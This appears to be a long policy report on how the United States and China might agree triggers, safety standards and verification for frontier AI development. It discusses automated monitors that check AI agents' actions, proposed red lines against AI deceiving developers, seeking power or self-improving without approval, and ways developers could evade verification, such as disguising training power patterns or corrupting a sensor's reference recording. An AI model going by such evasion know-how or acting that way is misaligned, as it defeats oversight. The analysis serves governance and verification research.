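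The other difficulty is timing, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They can test partly trained models and set the threshold for extra care some way below the capability level they fear. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for new tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. But that safety margin has to be wider when capabilities grow faster, and nobody knows how much wider it should be.

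### Length of task

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It is attractive as an early warning because it reduces many abilities to one number, which has risen for years. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

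Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If two governments had agreed on a trigger of 40 hours, a working week, they could not now establish whether any model had reached it.

New tasks are slow to produce because skilled people have to do them first, and timing a person on a month-long project takes a month. The tasks also need clear answers so that METR can score them, and real research often doesn't have them. A developer that wanted to delay the trigger could submit a weaker model than the one its own researchers use.

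### AI's share of AI research

If the main danger is that AI speeds up its own development, governments could try to measure that directly. Anthropic has published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does the work without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work had reached AL5.

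A treaty could specify a share, perhaps half, but the two sides would have to trust how each company calculated its own share. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. A company could lower its score without slowing anything down by making employees approve more steps.

The share also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 35% faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Progress in output per unit of compute eventually stalls unless AI can also do a larger share of the tasks, because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. The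 paper also says there is no commonly agreed measure of AI research automation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. The spending figures look the most promising for a treaty, because auditors already check company accounts and falsifying them can be a crime.

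### A doubling in the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that the company meets when AI-assisted research produces a sustained doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's attempts to apply it during 2026 are the best available test of a threshold based on speed.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but estimated the gain at less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version that METR read. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version described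 a factor above two as plausible, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". But according to the 9 November system card for its newest model, that model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

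All of this happened inside one company that wrote the threshold itself and invited the reviewers in. Two rival governments would have much more to argue about. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models. A government could defend 1.4 if it wanted to postpone the trigger, or 2.9 if it wanted to bring it forward. Surveys would not settle the matter, because Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than any of these estimates of the company's overall progress.

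A rival would also struggle to see the acceleration from outside. Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that it appears only when the analysis includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR's reviewers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the reviewers' work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that worries about sharing this evidence with readers in general would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials.

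Even so, a doubling probably comes early enough to be useful. Chan, Winter and colleagues judge in their paper that productivity gains have not yet reached the point that would start an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. Their central quantity is *r*, the return to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1, but fades if *r* is below 1, because new ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Governments that met every two months would then have more than a year and a half of progress, at today's pace, to discuss at each session.

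These figures are uncertain. Experiments may need so much compute that extra researchers, human or artificial, make little difference, and the evidence on this is mixed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. That is a reason for governments to agree on a response before the measurements are clear, since officials could not negotiate one during an intelligence explosion.

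| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | How could a developer game it? | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well | Better methods, or more work after the main run | Yes, before training starts |
| Dangerous capabilities | With access to the model | Weak testing | Only with a margin |
| Length of task | Up to about 16 hours | Submitting a weaker model | Probably, if METR can extend the scale |
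| AI's share of AI research | From internal records only | Reclassifying the work | Probably |
| Doubled pace of progress | With access to unreleased models | Choosing a convenient benchmark or baseline | Probably, but Anthropic says it has met it |

### Combining the measures, and deciding whose progress counts

No single measure is good enough, but a combination might be. Compute could determine which developers must report and submit to tests. Stricter rules would apply to any that showed either a dangerous capability or a large acceleration. A developer that could not show it was below both thresholds would be treated as above them, which would remove the incentive to test carelessly. If governments adopted Anthropic's doubling as one of the thresholds, at least one company would exceed it on the day they signed. Governments would have to accept that extra care is already due or choose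 a higher threshold, which would leave less time.

Governments would also have to decide whether the strict rules would apply to each developer only when it crossed the threshold itself, or to all developers once the first one did. If they applied separately, American companies would come under the rules first while Chinese companies kept catching up, perhaps for the six to twelve months that Amodei thinks separate them. Washington would probably refuse. If the first company to cross the threshold brought everyone under the rules, China would have to hold back while it was still behind, and Beijing would probably refuse. One compromise would be to apply the safety requirements to everyone at once, but any limit on speed only to developers above the threshold. China could then keep closing the gap as long as it met the safety requirements.

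### What a minimum standard could contain

Most proposals share a few elements, the most demanding of which is a test that a developer must pass before it may continue. Amodei's November proposal would have companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would run tests, and regulators could block training as well as sales, according to Mathur. Chan, Winter and colleagues add the option of limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. OpenAI promises to slow or stop if continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but it reserves that judgement for itself. It also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. A common standard would have to specify in advance which results count as unacceptable.

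Developers would also have to secure their models' trained parameters, or weights. Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. American officials would welcome stronger security because they worry about Chinese theft. But Chinese developers publish many of their best weights, and a rule requiring secrecy above some level of capability would stop them from doing so for their strongest models. The rule would also meet resistance outside China. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that open models help against the "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Negotiators might have to settle for requiring safety tests before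 anyone publishes weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

Containment should be easier to agree on, because a developer that isolates its experiments gives nothing away to a rival. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers require some tests and uses of automated research systems to take place on networks with no outside connection. They also want ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre without shutting the rest down.

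Governments would need to put numbers in such rules. On its most-used internal platform, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it, and blocked one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. A company with far weaker supervision could also claim that humans were in control. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control would become a standard only if the two governments specified how much an automated monitor may decide and what a person has to see.

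The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants are another precedent for the outside evaluators that Amodei proposes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to draw the evaluators from several organisations, so that no single one would have the only view. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's nationals such close access. Each would probably appoint its own evaluators, at least at first, and the two groups would need common methods for their findings to be comparable.

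Developers would also report incidents, including those involving models they use only internally, which existing laws cover poorly. A government could share these reports through the incident channel that the United States and China are discussing.

Some scientists would also set a minimum for safety work. In 2023, a group of Western and Chinese researchers asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety work in a sample week in July, or about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. Compute is only part of a budget, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large for a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Developers could also game such a quota easily, since much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

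China already has some voluntary safety measures to build on. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments that cover testing and dedicated safety teams. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The framework is similar in design to the American companies' policies and shares their weakness, which is that developers apply it to themselves.

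A standard could also do harm. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. An international standard could similarly favour one side if it set a rule that only that side's companies could meet, such as a test that required the latest American chips. China would therefore have good reason to insist on helping write the tests.

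### What governments have already accepted

Governments have discussed these questions at summits and in United Nations bodies since 2023. China and Israel have taken part in most of these discussions, but neither has accepted a binding limit on frontier AI in any of them.

| Forum | China | United States | Binding obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed | None |
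| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' session but did not sign | Signed | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Not a member | Founding member | None |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed the statement | Declined to sign | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | Supported both | Voted against appointing the panel in February 2026 | None |
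| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed | None |
| UN Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Took part | Took part | None |

At the Bletchley Park summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The signatories included China and the United States, which remains useful because neither can deny having acknowledged the danger. But on the second day, the hosts left China out of a smaller group's discussion of testing models before release.

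The governments in Seoul came closest to discussing triggers. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They mentioned models that could help with chemical and biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign. Also in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, voluntarily promised to set thresholds of their own choosing and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

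The Paris summit nine months later did not produce the common thresholds. The French hosts had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and access to AI, and the final statement contained little about catastrophic risk. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not, and Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. In New Delhi the United States and China again both endorsed a declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations, but it dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and left safety to voluntary cooperation. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two governments have therefore found it easier to sign the same declarations as those declarations have required less of them.

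The network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States, has run joint tests of models in several languages to find out why different laboratories get different results. An agreement would depend on this kind of work, because two governments cannot share a threshold if their testers would score the same model differently. China is not a member, but in 2025 it set up an association of its leading institutions to represent it in similar exchanges. Joint tests of an open-weight Chinese model would be a sensible first step, because both sides can already examine it without giving up secrets.

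The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is a forum for all member states, meeting first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel could still help with a trigger for extra care by publishing its own estimate of how far AI has automated AI research, which would carry more weight in Beijing than one from Anthropic or METR. But it would need company data, which no American company has to provide.

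In principle the Security Council is much more powerful than these bodies because it can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council held its first meeting about AI risks in 2023, where China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Amodei, Altman, Delangue and Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. Amodei asked for "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

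The United States and China replied differently. Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted each government to build its own expertise and cooperate internationally only by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Fu's position sounds closer to a treaty, but he did not propose a limit on any Chinese developer. Kratsios's position rules out a global regulator but still allows two countries to adopt matching rules at home, which may be the only form of minimum standard this American administration would consider.

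China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, plans for which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. It is meant to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. That access is its main attraction for them, and few would expect to get it from a treaty between the United States and China. A Chinese-led body is unlikely to settle limits on American companies, but it might later help bring other countries into a standard that the United States and China had already agreed on.

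One international AI agreement, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, binds the states that ratify it. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed under Biden, but China has not joined. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and exempts national security, so it would do little about a dangerous training run.

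### What scientists from both sides have agreed

Scientists have gone further than their governments, particularly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, the best-known computer scientist in China, have signed statements from these meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Others would bar systems from seeking power, deceiving their developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own.

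Of the measures that experts from both countries have endorsed, the line on self-improvement is the closest to a trigger. Work at AL5 on Anthropic's scale would clearly cross it, while work at AL4 would not, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises. But the wording doesn't specify how often a human must approve the work, so a researcher who approved a month of work by thousands of agents with one click could claim to have respected the line.

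At later meetings the scientists turned to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024 they proposed that a developer whose model passed certain early-warning thresholds should have to show convincingly that it was safe. This would address careless testing fairly well, since the developer would carry the burden of proof. They also proposed that countries prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that governments could verify. The signatories speak only for themselves, though. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so officials in Beijing have probably heard the arguments, but neither government has adopted the red lines.

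The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. They agreed that scientists should study how to assess the risks of AI systems, how to build trustworthy ones, and how to monitor and control them after release. They reasoned that even competitors can share some of this work, much as rival aircraft makers share information about safety. Nobody had to accept a limit, which helps explain why so many people could agree. A trigger for extra care would need better measurements, which research on risk assessment would help to supply.

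Governments may still worry that joint research would help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols (agreed procedures for doing something safely) may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

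By these criteria, most of a minimum standard is safe to discuss. American and Chinese engineers could agree how to isolate a test environment or what an incident report should contain without making either country's models more capable. Joint work on dangerous-capability tests is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains some knowledge of how to make one. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on the procedure and keeping the questions secret. Each would write its own test, give the model the same number of attempts and the same kinds of tools, and report the result on a common scale.

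## Whether a promise of care could be verified

If the United States and China each tested their own developers' models and reported the results, either could lie. A government that holds its companies back will want evidence that its rival is doing the same, early enough to respond if it is not. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines verification as the methods that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is following the rules, which is a lower standard than proof.

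### Two arms-control treaties

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of their missiles and the sites where they kept them. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors around the clock at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine that showed enough of each missile to tell the two apart. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing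 a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

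Inspections explain only part of the difference. Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons in the 1970s, but by 1987 they wanted to get rid of the missiles. Germ weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a vat that grows vaccines can grow anthrax. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it thought inspectors would learn commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

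AI accelerators resemble missiles in that few factories can make them and inspectors can count them, but like the vats, they can do either permitted or forbidden work. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no comparable method can yet show what harm an AI system might do.

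Model weights, unlike missiles, can also be copied to a drive, so an inspector who watches someone delete a model learns very little. A developer can retrain a model the day after the inspector leaves, whereas a missile stays the same between inspections. Most proposals therefore focus on how developers make a frontier model, which still takes thousands of chips, while storing one takes almost none.

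### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, and that its test results are genuine. To rule out undeclared uses, they must account for all the chips in known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so one poor check would make the whole system unreliable even if the others were excellent.

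A minimum standard for the final stages would need all four. A limit on training depends on finding every large run, and a requirement to test models achieves little if the developer can test one model and use another.

Some promises would be impossible to verify even then. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding that Bessent described in November. Another country could not observe an officer approving an attack that a machine has recommended.

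### The size of a large training run

California's law begins to apply to training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which perhaps 40% go to useful work in a large run, so a single chip would need about 2.9 million days to complete a run of that size. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

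The developer can use fewer chips for longer. About 7,000 chips would draw only 10 megawatts, but the run would last more than 13 months. A lower ceiling on computation is much harder to police. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 320 chips for 90 days and draw less than half a megawatt.

### Chip registers and supply-chain tracking

Inspectors can't tell whether 32,000 chips are missing unless they know how many exist. With a register, each manufacturer would record its chips as they left the factory, owners would report every sale, and inspectors would check a sample of locations. New chips are fairly easy to follow because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need.

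Older chips are the main gap in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, which would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

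An owner could also register a chip in one country and use it in another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The most likely way to cheat is to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in a device near the server.

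American officials are already trying cruder methods, such as hiding tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to require location checks in export-controlled chips, as Fudan University analysts noted. The institute sees these export checks as a rehearsal for an international agreement. That makes sense for the engineering but is less promising politically, because Chinese officials will have first encountered the technology as a way to keep chips from them.

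A register reveals how many chips each company has and where they are. Companies could accept that, but armed forces would object to listing their own. China would also have to open its domestic chip factories to inspection, and it has good reason to conceal their output while the United States is trying to restrict it. Governments could start registering new Nvidia chips fairly soon, but a register that both sides trusted would take much longer.

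### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. So much cooling equipment is rare on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

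A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP run would therefore need three or four containers, which satellites would not pick out.

Electricity records can help to find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so they could be mistaken for data centres. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. An operator could stay out of the records by generating its own electricity, and a government that was itself cheating could have its utilities falsify them.

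Satellites are the most ready of the methods and expose the fewest secrets. In the 10²⁶ FLOP example, they would detect a 45-megawatt site if nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think searchers could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the example. They also acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

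### Inspections and sensors inside data centres

On-site inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and follow the cables to check that the plans are complete. Under the draft treaty, they would have continuous physical access at first. A government could also demand a challenge inspection of a building it had not expected to find. The host might delay inspectors at the gate, but 32,000 chips fill about 4,000 servers weighing over 100 kilograms each, which staff could not move overnight.

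The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects parts of China's civil nuclear sector alongside Chinese regulators, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent. AI data centres are harder to open to inspectors because the same building may hold customers' messages, a company's most valuable model and work for the army. Governments could arrange basic inspections quickly if they wanted to, since the inspectors would need training but no new technology.

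Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, so a full pause would be simpler to verify than a slowdown, in which the chips keep running and inspectors have to establish what they are doing. Researchers hope to do this with power sensors. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which uses less power. For a large model, this cycle repeats about once a second. Power use is less regular when chips are serving users.

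Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the electricity supply of a simulated data centre. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight disguises, and only varying the amount of work in each step very widely was effective. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that training needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result, which makes the violation larger and easier to find in other ways. But a real data centre may be messier than a simulated one, and other machines with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

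A sensor on each chip's power cable gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 and taught a program to recognise only permitted work and flag anything else. The program caught all 188 bursts of training that he hid among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

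The weak point was the reference recording, about 28 minutes of permitted work that Kimpson used to set the alarm level. When he added 90 seconds of training to this recording, the program stopped detecting a training run that shared the chip with ordinary work, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working. A verifier would have to control the chip completely while making the reference, which an operator might not allow. The test covered only a single chip running a very small model.

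Power sensors reveal little about a model, and a suspicious government can clamp them to cables without trusting the chip or its maker. They are promising but unproven at scale. They are meant to show whether a data center is training a model or running one, a distinction that may matter less in the final stages. AI agents that do research spend much of their time running existing models, so power readings from a building full of automated researchers could look much like those from a building that serves the public.

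Inspectors could learn more from the data moving in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record this traffic so that inspectors could check it later. Harack and others proposed similar "digital perimeters" in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). A gateway could show whether the operator had left some traffic out of its declaration, but it would handle far more sensitive material than a power meter does, and it exists only as a design.

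### Training records and chips that log their own use

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed plan for verifying training runs. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check a run without seeing the model or its data. Software built into each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that explained each snapshot. They and the developer would then repeat part of the training together to see whether it produced the same weights. If no transcript accounted for a snapshot, the developer had run something it had not declared.

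Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country had a million registered chips and secretly used 32,000 of them for the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Each randomly chosen chip would have a 3.2% chance of being one of those used, so a check of 140 chips would be about 99% likely to include at least one. Governments have accepted random checks before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors choose which missiles to examine, and the United States did the same for Russian inspectors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI.

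A cheat would try to forge a training transcript that looked innocent and led to the right weights, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests for such forgeries. Repeating the training exactly is also difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit.

The transcripts contain a company's most valuable secrets. Shavit would therefore have inspectors work mostly with hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing it. Parts of the training would still have to be repeated, and Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small computing clusters that both governments help to guard.

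The logging also depends on the chips. Baker and colleagues think that chips with the right security features could give inspectors the fullest view, but that an untrusted supplier could build in a hidden flaw. American companies design most of the chips, so Beijing would worry that Washington could read or alter the logs, while Washington would worry that Chinese engineers had opened and changed the chips. Many older chips lack the security features, so their owners might have to replace them.

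Chips could also limit their own use. With offline licensing, a chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner obtains a new licence. A cap on the speed at which chips exchange data would still let them run models for users but make it hard to train a large model across many of them. These limits would enforce a rule as well as check it, so they are more dangerous to accept, because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. None of this is ready for use between rivals, and Shavit presented his design as a list of problems to solve.

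### Tests and deployed models

To verify a safety test, inspectors need to know that the developer tested the model it uses. They could take a hash of the weights during the test and compare it with a hash of the model running later. But the program that reports the hash could report a false one, so inspectors would also save a sample of the running model's outputs and repeat the calculation with the tested model on a trusted cluster. If the outputs did not match, the developer must have switched or altered the model.

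*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the British engineering firm Amodo, lists claims that verification might support, including that the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as feasible. But this check would be useful because it would cover internal research that power sensors may miss.

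A developer could evade the method by running an untested model on undeclared chips, or by sending only harmless work through the monitored ones. The samples could also expose customers' questions or a company's research. The method can show that a developer ran an agreed test honestly, but not that the test was any good.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report a violation wherever it takes place, whereas technical methods look for chips. Thousands of people help to build and run a large data centre, and at least some of the research staff would know what a secret project was for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention partly supports relying on whistleblowers. Pasechnik revealed a violation that satellites could not, but only about 14 years after the convention came into force.

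A government can evade whistleblowers by choosing a small, loyal staff. An engineer who told foreigners about a secret military project could face prison in China or Israel, and probably worse in China. As AI systems do more of the research, a violator will also need fewer people, so whistleblowers may become less useful when governments most need them.

Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it. Whistleblowers may reveal more than the violation, so they would need a narrow, private channel that kept trade secrets from rivals.

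Intelligence agencies can monitor AI projects without the other side's consent, and they are doubtless doing so already. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

### How long detection would last

If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the run in the example will soon be much easier to hide. The figures below assume a 90-day run unless otherwise noted. The last row assumes a new chip that does four times the work of an H100 for twice the power.

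| Way of reaching the same capability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site today | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One site today, over a full year | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| Five sites today | 6,400 each | 9 MW each |
| One site after one year of better methods | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| One site after two years | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| One site after two years, with newer chips | 900 | 2.5 MW |

Within two years, a training run that satellites could once have found would use less than the 10 megawatts they need to detect it. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, this would take one year. Random checks of chip logs would still work, but inspectors would have to examine about 1,300 chips out of a million instead of 140.

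A developer that splits a training run between sites has to move large amounts of data between them, which slows training and creates traffic that others could notice. Researchers are working on training methods that require moving less data between sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives this work as an example of research that states may want to ban.

Distillation from a stronger model needs even less hardware. The company that owns the stronger model might notice a large number of unusual queries, and an honest transcript would show where the data came from. If the stronger model is open-weight, the developer can run it privately, so no one else would see the queries. A limit on large runs would then cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but not those that copied it.

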